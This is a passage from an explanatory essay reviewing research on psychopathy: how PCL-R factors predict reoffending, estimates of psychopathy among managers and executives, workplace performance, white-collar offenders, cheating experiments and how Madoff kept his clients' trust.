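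Skeem and Cooke (2010), in *Is Criminal Behavior a Central Component of Psychopathy?*, extended the argument, warning that researchers had begun to treat the checklist as if it were psychopathy itself. The journal had held the paper back for years, reportedly because Hare's lawyers had threatened to sue for libel, according to Jarrett (2010), in *What's this psychopathy hoo-ha all about?*

Hare and Neumann replied that they had never considered criminality essential to psychopathy. They see the relevant trait as a broader tendency towards antisocial conduct, which need not be illegal. Factor 2 partly supports them. Only three of its ten items directly concern a criminal record (offending in youth, revoked conditional release and many types of crime), contributing at most 6 of its 20 points. A person could score on the rest by losing his temper, living off his parents and never keeping a job.

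But researchers can test which items predict reoffending. *Psychopathic Personality* describes a study by Walters and colleagues that compared the checklist's four facets in six samples. Adding the antisocial facet, which contains all three criminal-record items, to the other three improved predictions in all 11 tests, while adding the other three to the antisocial facet improved them in only two. The lifestyle facet, which covers impulsivity and irresponsibility without counting crimes, therefore did not match it. This is good evidence that past misconduct accounts for much of the checklist's accuracy.

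Past crime doesn't fully explain why Factor 2 predicts violence, though. The same review cites a study in which Factor 2 still predicted violence after adjustment for earlier criminal behaviour. The review also describes research with the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that doesn't give points for a criminal record, so its results are harder to dismiss as circular. The questionnaire's impulsive and antisocial factor predicted antisocial behaviour and risk of violence, but its fearless dominance factor did not. However, few studies have used the questionnaire this way, and fearless dominance measures confidence more than lack of guilt.

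The circularity matters less for predicting crime than for explaining it. A parole board that wants to know whether a man will reoffend has good reason to consider his record, so it isn't a problem for the board if some of the checklist's accuracy comes from there. But a researcher who wants to know whether missing guilt leads to crime can't use a score that rises with each kind of crime a person has committed. The weaker results for Factor 1 are more relevant to that question than the stronger results for the total score.

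### Poor self-control

Impulsivity could also explain why Factor 2 predicts reoffending. A man may leave prison wanting to stay out and still hit his landlord in an argument, because he doesn't stop to think about his parole conditions.

Psychologists study self-control with tests of executive function, the mental skills people use to plan, switch between tasks and hold back automatic responses. *Executive functions in psychopathy* (2024) combined 50 studies with 5,694 participants and found that people high in psychopathy did slightly worse at planning and at holding back responses. But these deficits were specific to lifestyle and antisocial traits. Interpersonal and affective traits were in some cases associated with better performance.

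*The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men* (Rodriguez, Allen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split among 811 prisoners. In one test of executive functioning, a person sees the word "red" in blue ink and has to say "blue", which means resisting the habit of reading the word. Men with higher scores on the antisocial facet did worse. For men of the same age with the same scores on the other facets, the model predicts that performance is about 0.4 standard deviations lower at the highest possible antisocial score than at the lowest.

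Men with higher Factor 1 scores did slightly better. This advantage was linked to the interpersonal facet (charm and lying). The affective facet (callousness and lack of remorse) had no significant relationship with any of the tests after correction for the number of comparisons. So Rodriguez's results suggest that smooth talkers may be good at holding back a response, but they give no reason to think that a lack of remorse improves self-control.

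These effects are small. Age and all four facets together explained about 3% of the variation in scores on the tests of holding back responses, and naming ink colours is very different from walking away from a fight. Rodriguez and colleagues also did not follow the men after release, so they can't show that poor self-control causes high scorers to return to prison. Poor self-control could also be partly a result of the men's antisocial lives, since years of drug use or fighting may have harmed it.

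In *Predictors of Sexual Recidivism*, Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2004) reviewed 95 studies of more than 31,000 sex offenders. They found that an antisocial orientation, such as an unstable lifestyle and a history of breaking rules, was an especially important predictor of non-sexual violence and of reoffending in general.

*Psychopathic Personality* describes a study of 691 offenders with antisocial personality disorder, whom researchers sorted into groups by their traits and histories. Two of the groups had many psychopathic traits. One was fearless and emotionally cold. The other was more anxious, less callous and more impulsive, and many of its members reported childhood abuse. Having more feeling did not clearly make the second group safer. After release, its members seemed somewhat more likely to be rearrested for violence, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

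### Errors in scoring missing emotion

Assessors agree less about Factor 1 than about Factor 2, so it might predict poorly because they measure it badly. As a rough rule, random scoring errors reduce a true effect as follows:

observed *d* = true *d* × √reliability

In the studies in which assessors scored people first, the effects were 0.29 for Factor 1 and 0.53 for Factor 2. If assessors had scored Factor 2 perfectly, the true effects would be equal only if the reliability of Factor 1 were (0.29/0.53)², or about .30. Any error in scoring Factor 2 would lower the required figure.

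Agreement on Factor 1 has sometimes been worse than that and sometimes far better. If the reliabilities were .60 for Factor 1 and .80 for Factor 2, the true effects would be about 0.37 and 0.59. Scoring errors therefore probably make Factor 1 look less predictive than it is, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two factors.

The errors could matter more outside research. Hawes and colleagues found that total PCL-R scores predicted sexual reoffending with an effect size of 0.44 when assessors scored people for research, but only 0.28 when they did so for clinical use. Poor agreement between assessors may be one reason for the difference.

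Assessors can also measure the wrong thing consistently. If two assessors both mistake embarrassment for a lack of remorse, they will agree, but their scores will still be a poor measure of how much guilt the person feels. Correcting for disagreement between assessors cannot fix this error.

### Whether the two factors multiply the risk

In the earlier example, the impatient trader needed guilt to keep him from cheating, but the patient one did not. If violence works the same way, a lack of guilt should increase it most in impulsive people, so the two factors together should predict more violence than the sum of their separate effects.

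Kennealy, Skeem and colleagues (2010), in *Do core interpersonal and affective traits of PCL-R psychopathy interact*, used 32 effect sizes from 10,555 people to test how Factor 1 (interpersonal and affective traits) and Factor 2 (antisocial behaviour and disinhibition) relate to violence. After removing the overlap between the factors, the effect was 0.40 for Factor 2 and 0.11 for Factor 1. Combining the two added an effect of 0.00.

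The figure of 0.11 is small partly because the factors overlap. Suppose Factor 1 correlates at .20 with later violence and Factor 2 at .27, which is roughly what Leistico's figures for violent offences imply, and the factors correlate with each other at .5. In a model containing both, their weights are:

- Factor 1: (.20 − .5 × .27)/(1 − .5²) = .09
- Factor 2: (.27 − .5 × .20)/(1 − .5²) = .23

The difference between the factors is modest, but the difference between their weights is large, because neither weight includes what the factors predict in common. This is a good reason to take seriously Hare and Neumann's warning about separating them. Some of what the factors share might be a disregard for other people that shows up both in how a man talks and in how he lives. But the overlap can't explain why Factor 1 also predicts less well than Factor 2 when researchers test each one alone.

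The lack of an interaction is harder to explain away, because a large one would probably have shown up in a sample of more than 10,000 people. But scoring errors make interactions hard to detect, and violence in anger may differ from cheating a business partner, which leaves more time to anticipate guilt.

A weak effect in these samples also doesn't mean that guilt has little influence on ordinary people, because most participants had already committed crimes. Those with normal guilt had offended in spite of it, perhaps because they were addicted, desperate or quick to anger, and the same problems could lead them to offend again. Guilt may have kept many other people from offending at all, but the studies don't include them.

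Factor 1 traits may also be related to particular kinds of violence. *The Role of Psychopathy in Subtypes of Aggression and Gun Violence* describes a community sample of violently injured people at high risk of violence. Only the affective facet was associated with reactive gun violence (shootings in response to a provocation or threat), while the antisocial facet was associated with planned gun violence. Many researchers would have expected the opposite, since they associate coldness with planning. The study did not follow people after release from prison, so it does not overturn the results on reoffending, but it gives some reason to think the affective traits are relevant to violence.

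### High scorers with no new violent conviction

Burt, Olver and Wong (2016) write in *Investigating Characteristics of the Nonrecidivating Psychopathic Offender* that about one in four psychopathic offenders have no new violent conviction even after long follow-ups. To find out what sets these men apart, they studied 123 offenders with PCL-R scores of at least 25, all of whom had spent time in a violence reduction programme. In the five years after release, 65 received a violent conviction and 58 did not.

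The 58 men had lower Factor 2 scores than the others, as expected from the meta-analyses, but surprisingly had higher Factor 1 scores. They were also older at release, had more support in the community and scored lower on other measures of violence risk. In further analyses, Burt and colleagues found that these men tended to have exploitative personalities and to have used violence as a means to an end, such as getting money.

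The findings don't show that callousness protects people from reoffending, partly because everyone in the sample had a high total score. Two men could each score 28, including one point from the items outside both factors. If the first scores 17 on Factor 2 and the second scores 12, their Factor 1 scores must be 10 and 15. When totals are equal, the man with the less disorderly past must have more of the Factor 1 traits, and he could look safer because of his past alone.

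But the men's totals varied, so this can't be the full explanation. If the factors correlate at .5 among prisoners in general, and scores are distributed much as they were in Rodriguez's sample, selecting men with totals of 25 or more would reduce the correlation to about zero. Callous men in the selected group would then no longer tend to be impulsive too, but that alone would not make them look much safer.

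Dropout from the treatment programme may have added to the selection. Burt and colleagues cite research linking high affective scores to dropping out, so callous men who stayed for months may have been unusually patient or keen to make a good impression. Age and support could also explain part of the result, since a man of 50 with a home to go to is less likely to get into fights than a man of 25 without one, whatever their scores. With only 123 men, chance could have contributed to the reversal too.

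The records also miss crimes that nobody reported or solved. Suppose 40% of careful, callous men and 40% of impulsive men commit a new violent offence, but the police catch half of the first group and 80% of the second. The conviction rates would be 20% and 32%, and the careful men would wrongly appear less violent. Burt and colleagues acknowledge that official records may not capture all reoffending. Men who use violence deliberately may take more trouble to avoid arrest. This bias could affect every meta-analysis that relies on convictions, and would tend to make Factor 2 look more important than Factor 1.

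Even perfect crime records would leave out much of what people mean by betrayal. The study counted the 58 men as successes because they had avoided a conviction for violence. A man with an exploitative personality could meet that standard and still persuade his sister to lend him her savings, then never repay her. To find out how often that happens, researchers would have to ask the relatives, employers and lenders who trusted these men after their release.

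## Surveys and ratings of psychopathy in companies

A man who stays out of prison may still mistreat his coworkers, and they can describe behaviour that the police never hear about. Researchers have asked bosses, colleagues and subordinates about psychopathic people at work, and have studied how psychopathy relates to promotions, appraisals and investment returns. But most public interest has focused on the claim that executives are often psychopaths.

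Hare helped start public interest in psychopathy in companies. After a 2002 talk to Canadian police, he told a questioner that some psychopaths are in the boardroom. The questioner was a journalist, and within days newspapers in other countries had repeated the remark. Hardly anyone had measured psychopathy in a company then, because few employers would let researchers in.

### The 203 managers

Paul Babiak, an organisational psychologist, gained access to seven companies in the United States by working for them as a consultant. *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) describes his assessments of 203 people whom those companies had picked for management development programmes, which companies offer to people they think are worth investing in. The group included 51 vice-presidents and 21 heads of companies or divisions, but also 45 professionals and salespeople who managed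 nobody.

Eight of the 203 managers (3.9%) scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. Most of the others had almost no psychopathic traits. About 80% scored between 0 and 3, and the average was 3.6, compared with about 22 for male offenders. In an American community sample of 514 people, only one person (0.2%) reached the equivalent score on a shorter version of the checklist. High scores seem more common among these managers than in the general public, but eight people are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 8%.

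The figure also can't be applied to executives in general, because the companies did not choose these people at random. They may have favoured charming candidates, which would make the figure too high, or left out managers they already distrusted, which would make it too low.

Babiak scored all the participants himself. He had far more information than most PCL-R assessors, since he had interviewed them, watched them at work and talked to people above and below them, in some cases over two years. He discussed some of the scores with Hare, but nobody else scored the same people, so we don't know how closely another assessor would have agreed.

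The scores also form an odd pattern for a trait that is a matter of degree. Eight people scored 30 or more, but only one scored between 25 and 29. One possible explanation is that assessors who saw a manager as a psychopath gave him high marks on every item, while those who liked a manager gave him low marks on every item. The items correlated strongly with each other (.59 on average), which fits this explanation but could also mean that the traits really do occur together.

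The companies had their own ratings of many participants. Five to ten people, usually chosen by the participant, had rated him anonymously, and his boss had appraised his performance. The table shows how these ratings correlated with total PCL-R scores.

| Rating | Correlation with PCL-R score |
|---|---|
| Communication skills | .33 |
| Strategic thinking | .30 |
| Creativity and innovation | .27 |
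| Leadership skills | .04 |
| Performance appraisal | −.41 |
| Management style | −.49 |
| Being a team player | −.71 |

High scorers came across as good communicators with interesting ideas, but they worked badly with others and their bosses thought they performed poorly. Babiak and colleagues conclude that psychopathy has more to do with "style than with substance".

The correlation of −.71 is probably too strong. Babiak based his scores partly on what people in the company told him, so a colleague who complained to him about a manager and also rated that manager poorly would have affected both measures. The researchers collected the companies' ratings separately, but that doesn't solve this problem.

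Psychopathy scores were unrelated to rank (r = .02), although a review by the British Psychological Society states that high scorers tended to hold higher positions. The scores were also unrelated to whether a company had listed someone as having "high potential". This second result is more surprising, because high scorers' poor appraisals should have kept them off those lists. Babiak and colleagues infer that the high scorers had manipulated the decision makers. But the companies may have valued creativity more than teamwork, and with so few high scorers, chance could also have hidden a disadvantage.

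### The "one in five" claim

Research presented at a conference in Melbourne in September 2016 gave a much higher figure. The Australian Psychological Society's press release, *Corporate psychopaths common and can wreak havoc in business, researcher says*, reports that Nathan Brooks, Katarina Fritzon and Simon Croom found "clinically significant" levels of psychopathic traits in 21% of 261 professionals. It compares this to the rate in prisons. The Independent covered the research under the headline *One in five CEOs are psychopaths, new study finds* (Agerholm, 2016), but the participants worked in purchasing and supply and were not a sample of chief executives.

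These professionals had filled in the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, and the researchers counted anyone who scored at least 1.5 standard deviations above its average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7% of the general population would score that high, so the group's rate was about three times what one would expect. But the figure of one in five for prisoners comes from studies using the PCL-R, so the comparison with prisons mixes two measures.

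Brooks also gave the questionnaire to three other groups and applied the same threshold. *Criminal and Noncriminal Psychopathy* (Brooks, Fritzon and colleagues, 2020) reports that 21 of 115 people from the community reached it (18.3%), as did 7 of 60 people in business (11.7%) and 4 of 44 offenders (9.1%). The samples are so small that chance could explain the differences. But if offenders reach the threshold no more often than the public does, an executive who reaches it doesn't necessarily resemble an offender.

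The business group scored unusually high on fearless dominance, the questionnaire's measure of confidence. Some of the 261 professionals may have reached the threshold partly because they were unusually confident, and confidence is weak evidence of whether they would feel guilty for cheating a supplier.

A week after the headlines, Fritzon and Brooks published a review article on psychopathy in high-functioning people, which the journal retracted in June 2017. According to Retraction Watch (2018), Fritzon had paraphrased part of another student's thesis, which she had examined, and said she had mistaken it for Brooks's draft. The retraction therefore gives no reason to doubt the 21% figure. The survey behind it appears in a separate chapter by Fritzon, Bailey and colleagues, in *Problem personalities in the workplace*, which set out to develop a test for screening employees. The 2016 press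 release promoted that test, so the researchers had an interest in the problem seeming common. (Babiak and Hare were also developing a test for use in business.)

*Personality differences and buyer-supplier relationships* (Croom, Fritzon and Brooks, 2021) again found more psychopathic traits than earlier corporate studies had, in two samples of executives. It also found a link between these traits and seniority, which Babiak had not. But the opening chapter of the group's own book, *Corporate Psychopathy* (Fritzon, Brooks and Croom, 2020), gives a range of only 3% to 12%, depending on the measure.

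### How the measure changes the figure

*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 samples totaling 11,497 adults, none recruited in prisons or clinics. The table shows its estimates.

| Samples | Estimated prevalence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 samples | 4.5% | 1.6% to 7.9% |
| Assessed with the PCL-R or its short version | 1.2% | 0% to 3.7% |
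| Assessed in other ways, mostly by questionnaire | 5.4% | 1.9% to 9.5% |
| Community | 1.9% | 0% to 5.0% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7% to 10.6% |
| Organisations | 12.9% | 3.2% to 24.7% |

Questionnaires gave a rate more than four times as high as the checklist did, partly because researchers choose the threshold. Three of the studies classified anyone more than two standard deviations above average as psychopathic, a rule that would include about 2% of a typical population even if everyone in it were kind. Two studies of students counted anyone who scored at least 3 out of 4 on half of the Levenson scale's 16 primary items, which a student can do by mildly agreeing with eight selfish statements.

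The 12.9% figure for organisations comes from only three samples, totalling 668 people: Babiak's managers, the purchasing professionals, and the staff of an Australian advertising agency, nearly half of whom had low-level jobs. The figure therefore isn't an estimate for chief executives.

Sanz-García and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the measure from that of the kind of people studied. The kind of people still made a significant difference, while the difference between measures narrowly missed significance (p = .055). But only one organisational sample had PCL-R scores, and its rate was 3.9%, so it is unclear how much of the high organisational figure is due to the questionnaires.

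In *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022) applied six definitions of psychopathy to the same 682 people. The rates were all low, around 0.55%, or about four people. The exact figure is uncertain because the researchers estimated psychopathy from a general personality questionnaire, and psychology students had recruited their own relatives and friends. Even so, the results suggest that a questionnaire produces low rates when researchers require people to have most of the relevant traits.

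Simple arithmetic also casts doubt on the claim that one executive in five is a psychopath. If 1% of a country's workers are psychopathic and 5% of workers become executives, the share could reach 20% only if every psychopathic worker became an executive. A smaller group of executives could contain a larger share, but only if companies strongly favoured psychopathic people for promotion.

### Who becomes a leader

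Researchers can test for such a preference without deciding who counts as a psychopath. In *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (2019), Landay, Harms and Crede combined 92 samples to study how psychopathic traits relate to becoming a leader and leading well. Landay and Harms, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, report that people with more of these traits were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders.

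If companies only slightly favored people with psychopathic traits for promotion, few executives would be psychopaths. Suppose these traits correlate at .10 with whatever gets people promoted, both follow a bell curve, and the top 5% become executives. The 1% of workers with the most psychopathic traits would then make up about 1.7% of executives. To reach the 4% that Babiak found, the correlation would have to be about .3.

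Landay and Harms also suggest that a moderate level of these traits may be best for a leader, because a bold person can make difficult decisions that others are afraid to make. But a bold manager with a normal conscience could have the same advantage, so this is no reason to think that callousness helps.

The results also differed by sex. Psychopathic tendencies made men more likely to become leaders, but women who had them were less likely to be seen as effective leaders. Landay and Harms interpret this as a double standard, in which people tolerate or even reward ruthlessness in men but punish it in women. That is plausible, but ratings of effectiveness are opinions. Without an independent record of how the women's teams performed, we can't tell how much of the difference is prejudice.

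Harms told Medical News Today that psychopathic leaders neither helped nor hurt a company's profits, but that their subordinates hated them. If so, a board that looks only at profits may see nothing wrong with a manager whose staff are miserable.

### Performance and misconduct

Researchers have also studied how psychopathy relates to ordinary work rather than leadership. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) linked psychopathy weakly to worse job performance.

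*The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks* (Roth and Klehe, 2025) reached a stronger conclusion from 166 samples with 49,350 people. It found that psychopathy substantially reduces the quality of people's work and their willingness to help beyond their formal duties, and substantially increases misconduct. Most of these effects were larger for secondary (impulsive and antisocial) psychopathy than for primary (callous and manipulative) psychopathy. They also varied with age, time in the organisation and rank.

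The difference between primary and secondary psychopathy resembles the pattern in reoffending, which Factor 2 predicts better than Factor 1. An impulsive clerk who misses deadlines and shouts at customers will get a bad appraisal whether or not he feels sorry afterwards. A callous but patient clerk has good reason to meet his deadlines because his pay depends on it.

Overlap between the measures could exaggerate the difference, as in the studies of reoffending, and so could undetected misconduct. A manager who takes credit for a junior colleague's idea, or quietly blames her for his own mistake, may do more harm than one who loses his temper, but his behaviour is less likely to be counted as misconduct.

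Callous leaders may do more harm when they have more authority. PsyPost describes a study in which leaders completed a questionnaire on boldness, meanness and disinhibition and reported how much control they had over pay and promotions. Subordinates rated their teams' performance, and the ratings were lower under leaders who were both mean and powerful. Some subordinates may have marked the team down because they disliked the boss.

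### Returns at hedge funds

Investment returns don't depend on whether anyone likes the manager. *Hedge Fund Managers With Psychopathic Tendencies Make for Worse Investors* (ten Brinke, Kish and Keltner, 2017) compared the personalities of 101 hedge fund managers with ten years of financial results. The researchers judged the managers' psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism from their nonverbal behaviour in videotaped interviews.

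Managers high in psychopathy earned less for their clients. Fortune (2017) reports that the average return between 2005 and 2015 was 7.27%, and that managers high in psychopathy returned 0.88 percentage points less. If those are yearly returns, $1 million would have grown to about $2.02 million with the average manager and $1.86 million with a manager high in psychopathy.

Clients nevertheless trusted these managers with their money, which generally came from institutions such as insurance companies and pension funds, according to the British Psychological Society. These professional investors could examine a fund's past results, which should have made it easier to look past a manager's charm. But returns vary so much from year to year that a client might need many years to notice a gap of 0.88 points.

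The study's weak point is its measure of psychopathy, which relied on how managers behaved on video. In Fowler's experiment with prisoners, even the combined ratings of 40 observers correlated only moderately with PCL-R scores. Some of the managers who seemed psychopathic may therefore have been merely overconfident, and overconfidence could itself lead to bad investments. The results count against the belief that ruthless people make better investors, but they don't show that a lack of guilt makes people worse investors.

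Kish worked for TeamCo, an investment firm whose founder had announced a month earlier that it would wind down. Institutional Investor's *Sports Cars Psychopaths and Testosterone* reports that the founder blamed the closure on a difficult market for hedge funds.

### Whether a few leaders do great damage

Clive Boddy, a management researcher, argues that a small number of psychopathic leaders can do enormous harm because of the positions they hold. A callous chief executive can dismiss thousands of people, drive out anyone who objects and take risks with other people's savings. Boddy has proposed that such leaders helped to cause the financial crisis of 2008.

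In *Leaders without ethics in global business*, Boddy, Ladyshewsky and Galvin (2010) surveyed 346 white-collar workers and reported more psychopathy at senior levels. This kind of research relies on employees' ratings of their managers rather than clinical assessments. An employee whose boss has humiliated him will probably call the boss callous, however the boss treats other people. He may also report more bullying and lower job satisfaction, so the survey would link "psychopathy" to both even if it measured little more than his resentment.

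Subordinates see things that a clinician would miss, and a manager may find it easier to charm a clinician in an hour's interview than to charm subordinates over two years in the same office. Subordinates' ratings are useful evidence that a manager treats people badly, but much weaker evidence that he is psychopathic, because he could also bully people out of anxiety or because his own boss expects it.

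Averages from large studies don't refute Boddy's argument, since one disastrous chief executive would barely affect a correlation based on thousands of employees. But the argument depends on how common psychopathic chief executives are and how much more dangerous they are than others. Suppose 1% of chief executives are psychopathic and each is ten times as likely as the others to ruin a company. They would cause 10/(10 + 99), or about 9%, of the failures. If 4% were psychopathic, they would cause 40/(40 + 96), or about 29%. Nobody has measured either number in a representative sample of chief executives, so it is unclear how much of the harm done by companies they cause.

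### Why hiring and promotion can favour a good impression

In the companies Babiak studied, bosses' appraisals and colleagues' ratings both contained warnings about people who scored high on psychopathy, yet some of those people were still on the lists for senior jobs. Charm should have little influence on promotions when a company decides them mainly on people's records.

One reason is that the companies were judging potential, which means predicting how well someone will do work they have not yet done. Babiak and colleagues observe that executives tend to judge this by "gut feel", and that bad reviews then do little to change their minds. They also describe how psychopathic traits can pass for talent. Grandiosity may look like self-confidence, and manipulation like skill at persuading people. An executive with no realistic goals may seem to have a vision, and one who feels nothing about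 dismissing his staff may seem tough enough to make hard decisions.

The people who decide on promotions also tend to see a manager at his best. He prepares for a presentation to the board, but he may not bother to be polite to an assistant, who often has little to gain by complaining. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that workers with abusive bosses tend to find another job instead of reporting the abuse, and the company then loses its best witnesses. A manager who changes jobs every two years may also leave before his decisions turn out badly.

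Candidates also often influence the evidence used to judge them. They choose their own referees, and Babiak's participants usually chose the colleagues who rated them. Some companies have dropped formal appraisals because they think appraisals discourage creativity, which leaves decision makers even more dependent on their impressions.

Brooks recommends that employers assess a candidate's character before looking at his skills. Psychopathy questionnaires are poorly suited to this because candidates can easily lie and psychopathy is rare. Landay recommends talking to a manager's peers and subordinates instead of relying on quarterly results. An employer could improve on this by choosing which former subordinates to call and asking how many people left the manager's team. The people making the decision should read the answers before they meet the manager, and explain their reasons in writing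 if they promote him despite those answers.

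## Studies of fraudsters and other white-collar offenders

Most managers in workplace surveys have no criminal record, so those surveys can't show whether psychopathic traits lead people to steal from those who trust them. Psychologists have therefore studied people in prison for white-collar crimes, which are non-violent crimes that use deception to make money. These offenders don't seem more psychopathic than other prisoners, but researchers have rarely compared their psychopathy scores with those of honest people in similar jobs. Experiments on cheating give clearer evidence that callous people are more willing to cheat for money, although most callous people stay honest even when cheating is easy.

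### Convicted managers and working managers

In 1993 Judith Collins and Frank Schmidt compared American white-collar prisoners with employees in positions of authority. The prisoners were less responsible and reliable, took more risks and had less regard for rules, according to *Some Personality Correlates of Business White-Collar Crime* (Blickle, Schlegel and colleagues, 2006). An integrity test, a questionnaire some employers use to screen applicants for dishonesty, separated the two groups best. *The Psychological Profile of White-collar Offenders* (Ragatz, Fremouw and Baker, 2012) adds that the prisoners were also more anxious and more outgoing. Anxiety doesn't fit the classic picture of psychopathy, but being in prison could have caused it.

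Blickle and colleagues ran a similar study in Germany with 76 prisoners who had held senior positions and 150 working managers. The prisoners' crimes included fraud, embezzlement and bribery, and had caused an average loss of about $1.9 million. The prisoners valued pleasure more than the managers did (r = .21) and scored higher on narcissism (r = .20), which includes grandiosity and a lack of empathy. The prisoners also chose to cheat more often in four imaginary situations, after adjustment for sex and for how much participants tried to look good.

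Surprisingly, the prisoners scored higher than the managers on self-rated conscientiousness. Blickle and colleagues suggest that diligence gives a manager the technical skill to commit fraud and the confidence that nobody will notice. If so, the impulsive and disorganised side of psychopathy would be a handicap in this kind of crime.

The study did not measure psychopathy itself. The researchers thought they could ignore it because an earlier study had linked it to violence, bullying and drug use but not to white-collar crime. But the participants in the earlier study came from outside the prison system, and probably few of them had had the chance to commit a large fraud.

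The finding about willingness to cheat is also doubtful. The simple correlation between willingness to cheat and being a prisoner was only .11, which was not significant, so the result depends on the adjustments. Blickle and colleagues say that the prisoners gave more flattering answers than the managers, perhaps because they hoped for early release. Yet the paper's description of its scoring implies that the managers gave the more flattering answers.

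### Fraudsters and other prisoners

Ragatz and colleagues studied three groups at an American minimum-security prison: 39 people who had committed only white-collar crimes, 88 white-collar offenders who also had other crimes on their records, and 86 other prisoners, mostly drug offenders. All completed the Psychopathic Personality Inventory.

Offenders with only white-collar crimes, white-collar offenders with mixed records, and drug offenders did not differ significantly in their total scores, in either of the questionnaire's two main factors, or in coldheartedness, the scale closest to a lack of guilt. Both white-collar groups were more confident than the drug offenders that they could influence people, and those with mixed records were also more ruthless and self-centred. Those with only white-collar crimes were the least inclined to justify crime and had led the least criminal lives,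 so an employer who checked their pasts would have had little warning.

With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a difference of less than about half a standard deviation. All the participants had also applied for a drug treatment programme that could take a year off their sentences, so they may not have been typical fraudsters.

A larger Spanish study found that economic offenders, most of them in prison for fraud or similar crimes, scored about 0.45 standard deviations lower on psychopathy than other prisoners. *Profiles of the Dark Triad in Economic vs. Ordinary Offenders* (Halty, Visedo and colleagues, 2026) gave questionnaires to 350 economic offenders and 332 other prisoners. The economic offenders also scored lower on narcissism and Machiavellianism (a calculating, manipulative approach to other people), but felt more able to influence others.

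Halty and colleagues warn that their short questionnaire may miss a cautious and charming form of psychopathy. That is possible, but low scores are not evidence that this form exists. A simpler explanation for the low scores is that some of the questions are about recklessness and trouble with the law, which are probably more common among burglars and drug dealers than among accountants.

*Psychopathic Personality Traits Scale (PPTS)* reports contrary evidence from American prisoners, among whom weaker emotional responses to others were associated with white-collar offending. Some fraudsters may therefore be unusually cold but lead otherwise orderly lives, a combination that a total psychopathy score would tend to hide.

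Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Pretending to Be Better Than They Are*, compared 34 Chinese prisoners who had defrauded people face to face with 31 members of the public. One of the fraudsters had posed as a government official and taken a deposit for a cheap house that he never delivered. The researchers expected the prisoners to be good at reading faces, because a fraudster who meets his victims has to judge whether they believe him. The prisoners recognised fear and surprise better than the comparison group but were worse at recognising happiness.

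The fraudsters and the comparison group from the public had almost the same total psychopathy scores and reported similar concern for others. The fraudsters scored much higher on coldheartedness (d = 0.99), but that scale may not have worked properly. In the comparison group, people who scored higher on it said they did more to improve other people's moods (r = .69), the opposite of what one would expect. The fraudsters also claimed to manipulate people less than the comparison group did, but they answered the questions in prison, with a police officer waiting outside the door.

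None of these studies shows that fraudsters are unusually psychopathic, but none is good enough to rule it out. *Fraud and corporate psychopaths* (2024) concludes that the link between the two still needs empirical research.

### Cheating when punishment becomes more likely

In an experiment, researchers can know who cheated, including people who would never go to prison. Jones and Paulhus (2017), in *Duplicity Among the Dark Triad*, offered online workers a small bonus for correctly calling a coin toss on a computer. They told the workers that a glitch allowed extra tosses and asked them to toss only once. The program made everyone lose the first two tosses and win the third, so nobody could earn the bonus honestly.

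Of 292 workers, 13% tossed again. Psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism predicted cheating about equally well, with correlations between .18 and .23.

Jones and Paulhus then repeated the experiment with 441 people and warned some of them that there would be random checks and that cheats' work would be rejected. A rejection could make it harder to find work on the site later. The warning reduced cheating from 17% to 10%. The correlation between cheating and psychopathy hardly changed (.17 without the warning and .15 with it), while the correlation with Machiavellianism fell from .21 to .05. The table shows approximate rates of cheating based on these correlations, assuming that cheating rises steadily with each trait.

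| Score on the trait | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy, one standard deviation above average | 23% | 15% |
| Psychopathy, one standard deviation below average | 11% | 6% |
| Machiavellianism, one standard deviation above average | 25% | 12% |
| Machiavellianism, one standard deviation below average | 9% | 9% |

Jones and Paulhus conclude that psychopathic people keep cheating when the risk is high, while Machiavellian people stop. But the warning seems to have deterred many people high in psychopathy too. They still cheated more than low scorers did, and high scorers often do the same in economic games when a partner can retaliate. The evidence is thin, because only about 20 people cheated after the warning. Once the researchers adjusted for the other two traits, the link between psychopathy and cheating among people who were warned was no longer significant (p = .069).

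Another of their experiments was closer to fraud. In each of five rounds, the 254 participants guessed which of three doors was the winner, and they later reported how many rounds they had won. The program let everyone win exactly once. Only 8% claimed more than one win, and they tended to score higher on psychopathy and Machiavellianism (both r = .24). Narcissism was unrelated to overclaiming. A false report is harder to excuse than a second coin toss, which people can justify by telling themselves that the first was unlucky.

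In *Filling in the missing pieces*, Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck (2024) tested 1,916 people on two paid cheating tasks about five weeks apart. People higher in psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism cheated more, almost entirely because those traits share a general willingness to put oneself first at other people's expense. Impulsivity was unrelated to cheating.

This differs from reoffending, which the impulsive and antisocial side of psychopathy predicts best, perhaps because making a false expenses claim takes more thought than assaulting someone. Impulsivity may still matter when a cheat has to weigh a quick gain against a later punishment. This would fit *From Embezzlement to Antitrust* (Karandikar and Jones, 2025), in which people high in psychopathy leaned towards simple, risky crimes such as embezzlement, while people high in Machiavellianism preferred complex, less risky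 ones such as breaking competition law. But these were stated preferences, and participants may never have had the chance to act on them.

### How Bernard Madoff kept his clients' trust

Bernard Madoff ran a respected share-trading business in New York and had been chairman of the Nasdaq stock market. He also managed money for private clients, and told them he bought shares in large companies and used options to limit losses. In reality, he put their money in a bank account and paid withdrawals out of other clients' deposits, which is known as a Ponzi scheme.

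Many clients came to Madoff through friends, relatives, Jewish charities and country clubs. A new client could see that people he respected had invested for years and had always got their money when they asked for it. Some clients had known Madoff for decades and regarded him almost as family. He also turned some investors away, so those he accepted felt that he was doing them a favour.

These recommendations were weaker evidence than they seemed. If one member of a club invests and nine others follow, the eleventh is relying on one person's judgement, and that person may never have checked anything. Madoff's reputation was real, but it came from his trading business, not the fund.

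Clients also relied on a track record that Madoff's own staff had fabricated. The staff used old share prices to choose trades after the fact, and the statements they produced showed steady gains year after year, with very few losing months.

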